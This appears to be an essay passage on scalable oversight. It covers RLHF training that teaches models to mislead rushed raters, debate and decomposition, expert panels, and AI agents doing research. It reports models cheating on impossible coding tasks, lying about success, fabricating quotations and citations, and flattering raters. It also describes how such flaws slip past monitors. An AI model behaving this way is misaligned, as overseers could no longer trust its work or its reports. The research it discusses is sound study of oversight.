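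One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's "persona" into traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when changes in the data make the model less accurate. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

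The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas, which the human authors thought were reasonable, resembled the authors' own. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' problems began when their ideas ran into difficulties. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about 5. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial tests, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing of the kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

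Over about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither agent started over, although each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

A single rerun of the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

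These reviews are some evidence that experts can still judge AI research well. Nguyen was certain of his verdict, and David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, was confident. Both gave specific reasons, and anyone who understands the "proof by example" objection can see why it is serious. Africa also noticed that the text was so dense and full of hedges that it often obscured what the agent had done.

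But the experts had an easy case, because the papers were worse than their own work, whereas premise 2 is about answers above the judge's level. The sample included no good AI papers, so the experiment can't show whether the experts would have recognised one, or whether they would have caught a subtle mistake in a paper that was otherwise better than theirs. The experts also knew an AI had written the papers, were co-authors of the study, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues discuss these biases and have released the reviews so that others can check them. They think the papers were bad enough that the verdict isn't in doubt, and they are probably right.

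Few AI answers will be reviewed by an expert with plenty of time. A reviewer at an ordinary conference may have a few hours and may not be an expert on the question. Kirgis and colleagues mention that a 2025 workshop blind-reviewed three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. They don't treat this as strong evidence that the research was good, because AI papers take little effort to produce, and developers can submit many and report only the successes. The result does show how much the apparent quality of AI research depends on who judges it.

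### Philosophers grading AIs that grade better AIs

If people can recognise philosophy that is somewhat better than their own, they may be able to use this ability repeatedly. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the escalating ladder. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical competence and grade AIs on them, and developers adjust the AIs to get better grades. The result should be AIs somewhat better at philosophy than their human graders. Those AIs grade the next generation, which becomes better still, and so on. At each step the graders only have to judge work slightly above their own level. (Debate between AIs, a method of scalable oversight, relies on a related hope.)

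His evidence is the Parfit example. People can clearly see how good Parfit is, but they have help from decades of objections and replies by other philosophers, and they usually know his reputation before they read him. People judging a new argument from an AI would have no such replies or reputation to go on.

Chess shows how much seeing the outcome can help someone judge. A weak player knows that a grandmaster is better than she is because the grandmaster wins. But she would often choose wrongly between two grandmasters' suggested moves if she couldn't see how either game ended. Philosophy has no comparable outcome to check. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to biology, where a competent enough person can see that the theory of evolution is true, and he expects that enough philosophical competence would similarly reveal the truth of some moral theories. But biologists became competent partly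 by testing their ideas against fossils and living things.

It also matters how far the work is beyond the judge's own ability. A good graduate student can probably recognise a better one. Carlsmith doubts that average workers from an online task marketplace could evaluate new research in string theory, a very mathematical part of physics, even with AI help.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues provides a little support for the ladder. Its AI reviewers kept rejecting papers that the agents couldn't improve, which suggests that AIs may recognise good research before they can produce it. But every final draft was bad and the reviewers rejected them all, so nobody can tell whether they were responding to quality or would have rejected any paper.

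They were also more lenient than the human experts, usually choosing "weak reject", and tended to list the fatal problems next to trivial ones. The agents gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts. A grader on the ladder would have to notice faults and correctly judge how serious they are.

Suppose people are almost perfect at judging philosophy slightly better than their own, and each generation of AI graders is too. Small losses still compound. If each step keeps a fraction *k* of the right standard for good philosophy, *k*ⁿ of it remains after *n* steps. With *k* at 95%, ten steps keep 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With *k* at 99%, ten steps keep about 90%.

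Taking fewer, larger steps doesn't necessarily help. Five steps at 95% keep about 77%, which is worse than ten steps at 99%.

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *k* and it isn't obvious how to measure a percentage of a standard. The calculation assumes that human philosophers start with the right standard, that every step loses the same share of what remains, and that nothing lost ever comes back. The last assumption may be too pessimistic, because a more competent AI might notice and correct its graders' mistakes, as students sometimes do with their teachers. The first two may be too optimistic, because the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments did not start with a perfect standard, and losses could grow as the AIs' arguments move further from anything a human can follow.

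Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability to recognise better philosophy might stop at some level, though he would find it a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly. A slow decline would also cause trouble, because even a drop from 99% to 95% would make a large difference. Forethought, the research organisation that published his essay, also interviewed him for a podcast. The interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, was sceptical that AIs evaluating other AIs would work as well as the plan requires.

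Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building several ladders and trusting the AIs where they agree. This would catch mistakes that arise on only one ladder. It would help less with a mistake in the first set of human grades, because every ladder would start from those grades. If the human graders were like the judges in Yudkowsky's essay contest, the AIs might agree for the same bad reason that the judges did. Using philosophers from rival schools as the graders would help with biases that differ between the schools, but not with biases common to all of them.

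## What training on human approval does to answers no one can check

A bias that all reviewers share does more damage when developers train an AI on the reviewers' verdicts. A rater who misses a mistake in an AI's answer teaches the AI to give more answers like it, whereas a reviewer who misses the same mistake in a paper lets only one bad paper through. According to premise 3, an AI trained this way gives answers that win approval, whether or not they are right.

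### How approval becomes a reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things a developer might reward. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for training on human approval.) Developers want to reward correct answers, but they can collect only people's opinions about which answers are correct, usually from people in a hurry. Collecting opinions on every answer an AI gives during training would be too expensive, so the AI's actual reward is a second model's prediction of those opinions.

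The second model gives each answer a score. In the most common version, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

A rater is predicted to have a 50% chance of preferring either of two answers with equal scores, and about an 88% chance of preferring an answer that leads by 2. Developers adjust the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. Truth affects the scores only through the raters, so if they tend to prefer a false answer to a true one, the false answer gets the higher score, and nothing later in the process corrects it.

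Developers still use people's preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's training and safety tests, mentions workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between answers.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a medical study shows that a drug works. Raters approve a correct answer 95% of the time, a wrong answer with an obvious arithmetic mistake 10% of the time, and a wrong answer that subtly confuses cause and effect 80% of the time. The AI gains 70 percentage points of approval by replacing the obvious mistake with the subtle one, but only another 15 by replacing the subtle mistake with the correct answer. Training therefore discourages obvious mistakes much more strongly than subtle ones.

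### Which errors survive

Reviewing answers has a similar effect even without any training. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong answers, half have obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have subtle flaws, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers catch 450 of the obvious flaws and 100 of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. But of the 450 wrong answers they miss, 400 have subtle flaws. A second review of the same kind would catch 45 of the 50 remaining obvious flaws and 80 of the 400 subtle ones, or about 28% overall.

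Even 28% may be too high, because it depends on a second reviewer having a 20% chance of noticing a subtle flaw that the first one missed. If the two reviewers share a blind spot, that chance could be close to zero.

Training changes which mistakes the AI makes. In a very simple form of training, the developer has the AI imitate only the answers that reviewers approved, and the AI then produces each kind of answer as often as it appeared among them. The table shows what happens to every 1,000 wrong answers.

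| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Share that one review catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 500 | 55% |
| After one round | 111 | 889 | 28% |
| After two rounds | 15 | 985 | 21% |

The AI may still become more accurate overall. If it also started with 1,000 right answers, and reviewers approved 95% of those, wrong answers would fall from 50% of the total to 32% after one round and 26% after two. However, the remaining mistakes would be harder to find.

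The result is different if reviewers share a bias against the right answer. Suppose they approve 60% of right answers but 80% of subtly wrong ones. Wrong answers fall to 43% after the first round, because the obvious mistakes disappear, then rise to 47% after the second and 54% after the third. The AI ends up less accurate than before training, even though its approval rate rose in every round.

These numbers are made up, and real training is more complicated, but they show that premise 3 combines two claims. The milder one is that training leaves behind the errors people miss, which is true whenever people miss some kinds of error more than others. The more serious one is that training can make answers worse, which requires raters to prefer some wrong answers to the right ones.

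### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested what training on approval does. They chose tasks with answers that could be checked, so that they could compare people's judgments with what was correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

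The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other with a reward based on people's judgements of this task. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the first reward and 6.0 with the second, and by 14.3 points for programs. The answers were hardly more correct than before, and the judges became much worse at telling whether they were right.

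| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The readers had two answers to choose from, so a mistake rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

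Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fallacies harder to see. In one case it made up a quotation containing economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The programming model learned to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. One of these passed every test the judges wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

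The researchers also tried to find such errors with a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this model, which nobody had trained to mislead anyone.

Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. Developers can use this fix only where they have ground truth.

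The experiment has serious limits. The models were small even for 2024, and hardly anyone could read all of a typical passage in three minutes. Judges given an afternoon might have done much better. The programming result also follows partly from the design, because the researchers rewarded programs for passing just the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because it matched the judges' opinions almost as well as one judge's opinions matched another's. Still, the reading results are better evidence for premise 3. They show that approval can rise without a rise in accuracy when judges are rushed, but not how often this happens with careful experts.

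### Flattery, overselling and false claims of success

People tend to approve of confident, long or flattering answers, and Wen and colleagues list all three as weaknesses a model could exploit. There is little independent evidence on how much current models flatter. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this model flatters people less than the company's earlier models and other leading models. That is encouraging, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

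Overconfidence seems harder to get rid of. Anthropic tested the later Claude Opus 5 and found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. Raters who reward confidence could produce this pattern, but so could other parts of training.

Impossible coding tasks provide a cleaner test of overselling, because the only honest response is to admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time by default. Anthropic also found that telling the model not to cheat reduced this to 12.5%. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran a similar test for OpenAI and found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4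 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive in Apollo's other tests of covert action. The 45% and 29% figures can't be used to judge which company's model is more honest, because one measures attempts to cheat and the other measures lies about success.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse in another set of tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested before. METR couldn't say how capable the model was, because the estimate depended on how it treated the cheating. The model could handle tasks that take people about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding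 record*, adds that leaving out the suspicious attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400.

Serious misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. Making up research results was one example. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to name large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it put its answer on the internet and cited that.

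These cases are only indirect evidence for premise 3. Developers often train coding models with automatic tests, so a model may have learned to cheat from badly written tests rather than from raters. The cases do support a broader version of the premise, that training on any imperfect measure rewards whatever scores well. Testers also caught every one of these cases, since they could discover that a program didn't work or that the model had written a source itself. They couldn't expose a false claim to have solved Newcomb's problem in the same way.

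### Persuasion without accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that false claims are no less convincing than true ones. If they were less convincing, an AI would have less to gain from misleading raters. In the paper's first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

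The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters still lost by about 4 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. With the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37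 to about 12.

The number of claims in a group of conversations predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Raters like these would reward a long list of false claims about as much as a long list of true ones.

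The effect extended to actions as well as opinions. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so none of this shows that training on approval makes AI systems more persuasive. The people it persuaded also weren't experts studying an argument at their own pace. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so greater knowledge seemed to help a little.

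The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about politics but less so about training, because raters score an argument right away and will have already rewarded it even if they see through it months later.

### What developers can do about it

Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults. Customers don't want code that only appears to work, and Carlsmith points out that difficulty evaluating AI work holds back many kinds of profitable automation, so he expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation. But he cautions that this may not be enough for alignment research, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and the solutions may arrive too late.

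Commercial pressure to fix bad answers depends on customers noticing them. If a committed one-boxer asks about Newcomb's problem and gets an eloquent case for taking one box, she will probably be satisfied, and so will a two-boxer who gets the opposite answer. A company that made its AI less agreeable might lose customers. It could test for this kind of flattery without knowing the right answer, by posing as a one-boxer and then as a two-boxer and checking whether the AI's answer changes. That test would miss a bias that nearly all raters share, because the AI would give everyone the same wrong answer.

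Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because this suggests that testers would notice more serious problems too. But METR said it might worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

In the earlier example, reviewers caught 550 of the first 1,000 wrong answers. If they later catch only 278, the AI may be making about half as many mistakes, or it may be making just as many, with most of them now subtle. Researchers can find out which by scoring a sample of answers against ground truth, but they have no way to tell on a contested question, where there is no ground truth.

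Graders could also reward good reasoning instead of agreement, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests for philosophy. This would remove one reason for an AI to flatter its graders, and it would penalise arguments that plainly don't work. But judging reasoning to be good is also a form of approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more coherent after training. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to shorter, slower messages, people rated the strength of its arguments about 12 points lower, so length and speed seem to have impressed them.

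On contested questions, even graders who judged reasoning perfectly could give the same marks to arguments for opposite conclusions. Training would then not push the AI towards either one, and its conclusion might depend on something unrelated to the truth, such as which view was more common in the text it first learned from.

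## Helping people judge: decomposition, debate and expert panels

Training on approval would do less harm if the people giving it were better judges, and AI systems might be able to help them. The first half of premise 4 is that this help will not be enough. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, nearly always on questions with known answers, and the results are mixed.

### Four kinds of help

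Suppose an AI writes a 300-page report recommending that a town build a flood barrier, and nobody on the town council can assess all of it.

With decomposition, the AI splits its recommendation into smaller claims, such as how often the river will flood, how much damage a flood would do and what the barrier would cost. It splits any claim that is still too hard to check. People judge the smallest claims, and their verdicts combine into a verdict on the whole. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends this approach for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where developers have no outcomes to train on. (Ought was a non-profit research lab.)

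In a debate, one AI argues for the barrier, another argues against it, and a human judge picks the winner. If the second AI objects that the cost estimate leaves out maintenance, the first has to show where the report includes maintenance costs, and the judge may need to read only one page. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

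AI-written critiques are a simpler method, in which an AI lists possible flaws in the report and a person decides which are real. This depends on the AI being able to find the flaws, but *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one from scratch.

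Finally, the council could ask several specialists about the parts they know. A hydrologist could judge the flood forecast and an engineer the design.

All four methods replace one hard judgement with easier ones. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume one person can judge each of the smaller questions correctly, and experts may disagree about some of them. They think decomposition is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true in alignment research. (Combining the verdicts is a further problem when the same mistake could affect several of them.)

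### A debate about Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking. Suppose one AI argues that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third, and another argues for one half, both using arguments that philosophers have made.

The one-third AI lists three possibilities: this is her only waking after heads, her first after tails, or her second after tails. The two tails wakings would feel the same, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that this was her first waking, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the coin is fair. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, so heads has a probability of one third.

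The one-half AI accepts the list and the arithmetic, and agrees that the two tails wakings are equally likely. But it rejects the claim about what she should think if she learned that this was her first waking. Before she fell asleep, she gave heads a probability of one half. She knew she would wake either way, so she learns nothing new by waking. Heads should stay at one half, which leaves one quarter for each of the tails wakings.

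The one-third AI then works out what follows from this. If she now learns that this is her first waking, the probability of heads becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

But the researchers wake her the first time however the coin lands, so they could toss it after that waking. She would then have to believe that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet has a two-thirds chance of landing heads.

The one-half AI accepts this odd result and replies that the other view has an odd result too. On that view, she goes to sleep thinking that heads has a probability of one half and wakes up thinking it is one third, although nothing has happened that she didn't expect.

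A judge with no training in philosophy could follow this debate and check every calculation, and the debate would have exposed any AI that made an arithmetic mistake. By the end, the judge only has to decide which of the two odd results is harder to accept, but philosophers who know both results disagree about this. The AIs could go on to argue about whether "I am awake now" counts as new evidence, but philosophers disagree about that too.

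Neither AI lied, so even if lies are easy to refute, that doesn't help the judge. Training an AI on many such verdicts would reward it for defending whichever result the judges found less odd.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail on a question that has a definite answer. Suppose an AI claims that a certain number with 2,000 digits is prime, when it is the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each. The AI divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false.

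The opposing AI can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is practically impossible. When the judge asks which of the million claims is false, the opposing AI can't answer. A judge who doesn't understand the test may conclude that the argument has no flaw.

Debate can run into the obfuscated-arguments problem. An AI can turn an easy question into many hard ones, and its opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere without being able to find it. The AI that made the argument may not know where the mistake is either. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some are correct.

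*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different kind of debate to deal with this. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way.

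In the example, the estimator could say that each range has a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor. With a million ranges, it should then expect one false claim, which is enough to make the argument fail, and it doesn't have to know which claim is false. The prover has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, but it has no good way to do this if it doesn't know where the factor is.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the method's mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses, provided the arguments are stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change its conclusion.

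The argument about the million ranges is not stable, because if each claim is 99.9999% likely, there is probably a false one somewhere, but if each is 100% likely, the number is certainly prime. So if the number really were prime, an honest AI that used this argument might lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety, because an honest estimator can beat a wrong argument even without it. But without stability, some correct arguments may fail too.

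This is progress on hidden flaws, at least in theory. But it wouldn't help much with the Sleeping Beauty problem, where everyone can already see which claim is in dispute.

### Debates with known answers

In some of the better-known experiments on debate, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers ensure is right only half the time. According to Recchia and colleagues' description of the results, judges did better with debate, and a stronger consultant made the judge less accurate because the judge agreed with it more often.

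Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, since anyone who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. A real AI adviser argues for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of adviser with weak language models as the judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage overall. Debate helped when the AI's own answer was wrong and hurt when that answer was right.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that most of the positive results come from experiments in which the debaters could see material the judge couldn't, such as the passage a question was about. When judges had the same material, debate sometimes did worse than letting the judge answer alone. A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a passage by quoting it, but it is harder to help a judge who has read everything and can't follow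 the reasoning, which is the situation premise 2 describes.

Jiang and colleagues tested this harder situation. They collected 620 multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were much weaker models. In some runs the strong models debated, each defending its first answer for five turns. In others, which the researchers call disagreement resolution, the strong models worked together to find the crux (the specific point behind their disagreement) and could change their answers.

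| How the judge decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

On each question, one of the two models was right, so a judge choosing between them by coin toss would have been right half the time. On average, judges who watched a debate did no better. Disagreement resolution was clearly better, beating debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and questions. But a judge who knew which model was stronger and always accepted its first answer would have done slightly better still.

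It also isn't clear how much judging took place. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge that the researchers analysed accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the mistakes must therefore have come from the models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, one pair of models fell into this trap so often that the judges scored about 57% after reading independent arguments but only about 38% after disagreement resolution.

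The researchers assume that both models are honest and say that neither method is safe otherwise. They also found that debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution with a stronger judge, so debate may suit judges who can follow most of the argument.

The researchers could count the agreement traps only because the questions had reference answers. If two AIs discussed the Sleeping Beauty problem and agreed on one third, they might have found the truth, or they might have learned the same preference from similar text. A judge who accepted 605 out of 607 such answers wouldn't find out which had happened.

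### Checking an answer you have already seen

Another problem is that human judges often know the AI's answer before they start. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to give it too much weight, which is called confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues tested how much this bias matters when people check an AI's answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, one correct. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They guessed first, then questioned the AI for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is a very short debate.

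Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, which matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

In 72 conversations, people got the right answer even though the AI had chosen the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the AI simply changed its answer. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. The AI was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023 that often contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this kind of questioning may not work on a model whose wrong beliefs are consistent. An AI trained to defend a philosophical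 position might well be consistent.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet. Half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

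The people with the list scored 73% and the people without it scored 74%. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Ten other people, who used the internet but never saw an AI answer, scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, but ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the freelancers back.

The freelancers' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. After 20 minutes of research, they had on average become more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have taken support for any part of an answer as support for the whole. For example, an AI might translate nine words of a Lojban sentence correctly and one incorrectly. Someone who looks up three of the correct words will trust the whole translation more.

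Decomposition could make people worse at judging AI answers. If an AI splits a long argument into 200 claims, a reviewer who checks 50 and finds no mistakes may feel sure of the conclusion even if the argument depends on one claim she didn't check.

The studies used very simple methods, and experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to be useful. A current model would probably write better ones. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI help can't work, but good evidence that sensible-sounding help may do nothing. Participants felt that their research had made them better informed, so without the answer key nobody would have known that the help hadn't worked.

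An earlier success also needs careful interpretation. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the model for more than one turn. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more, because people will less often know something the model doesn't.

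### Pooling what experts know

A group of experts may know enough to judge an answer that none of them could judge alone. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgements like this.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the specialist's own answer is the right one. When the specialist says no, they check whether the AI chose that answer. An AI that is always right never chooses an answer that a specialist has correctly ruled out. An AI that is wrong will sometimes avoid it by luck. If the AI avoids the ruled-out answer a fraction *q* of the time, its accuracy is estimated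 by

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers and an AI that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, this gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to know the right answer to any of these questions. But ruling out one answer provides less information than giving the right one, so in this example the researchers would need almost four times as many judgements to get an equally precise estimate.

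The method did fairly well on summaries of medical papers, where the AI had to name the type of disease. It gave an estimate of 69%, compared with 70% from ordinary scoring. The estimates were much less precise on a small set of financial reports with 16 possible industries. Yin and colleagues used the known answers to work out what perfect specialists would have said, instead of asking real ones. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show how often a real heart specialist would be wrong.

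For Sleeping Beauty, the method fails at the first step because philosophers disagree about which answers are wrong. Those who favour one third would confidently rule out one half, and vice versa. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply when the right answer is unclear.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) deal with disagreement more directly. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluations of AI systems. They interviewed experts about how they judge AI answers, wrote down their standards, and built an AI judge that applies them. They tested the judge on AI answers about the news.

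One standard was whether an answer was politically neutral. Two experts separately judged about 160 answers, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less about which way the biased answers leaned, scoring 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67. The AI judge matched the experts' final verdicts on neutrality well, scoring 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

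The researchers also had two AI coding agents write their own standards for judging sources. The agents' agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was only 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge built on expert standards. But the experts' definition of a bad source included commercial and informal sources, and the agents never saw the experts' verdicts. The low agreement therefore shows that the agents didn't guess the experts' definition, but not that this definition was better.

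The experts' judgments were the only ground truth in this experiment. When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert decided. If the disagreement seemed deep and reasonable, the question went to a larger group, which could settle it by majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is different from objective truth, and that another panel of equally good experts might have reached different verdicts.

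Voting makes sense in a newsroom, where somebody has to choose a policy, but it is a poor way to find out whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. A panel of decision theorists would probably vote for two boxes, as most of those in the PhilPapers survey did. An AI judge built on their verdicts would then mark down thousands of one-box answers, and people who saw only the marks might think the question was settled.

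Goldfarb and colleagues plan to record disagreements so they can test whether an AI recognises when certainty is unwarranted. This seems a better use of expert panels on contested questions. An AI could learn to report that decision theorists are divided and explain why. People could check that report against surveys, though they would still have to decide what to do.

### When nobody has the missing knowledge

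Carlsmith understandably doubts that AI help would enable online workers to evaluate string theory. An AI could split a paper into a thousand steps, and the workers could check the arithmetic in some of them. But for other steps they would have to judge whether an approximation is legitimate, and just understanding that question takes years of study. If two AIs debated the question, a worker might choose the one that sounded more like a physicist.

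Carlsmith offers this as an impression, but researchers could test it by giving workers the best AI help available and comparing the workers' verdicts with those of string theorists. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, on tasks that are easy for experts to judge and hard for everyone else. They also suggest using finished research that is too recent to be in the AI's training data.

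In an experiment like that, as in the experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, the judge lacks knowledge that other people have. Such experiments can show whether a method passes knowledge on to people who lack it. A method that did would be very valuable, because most people who rely on AI answers won't be experts. So far the results are too mixed, and the models tested too old, to say how well such methods can work.

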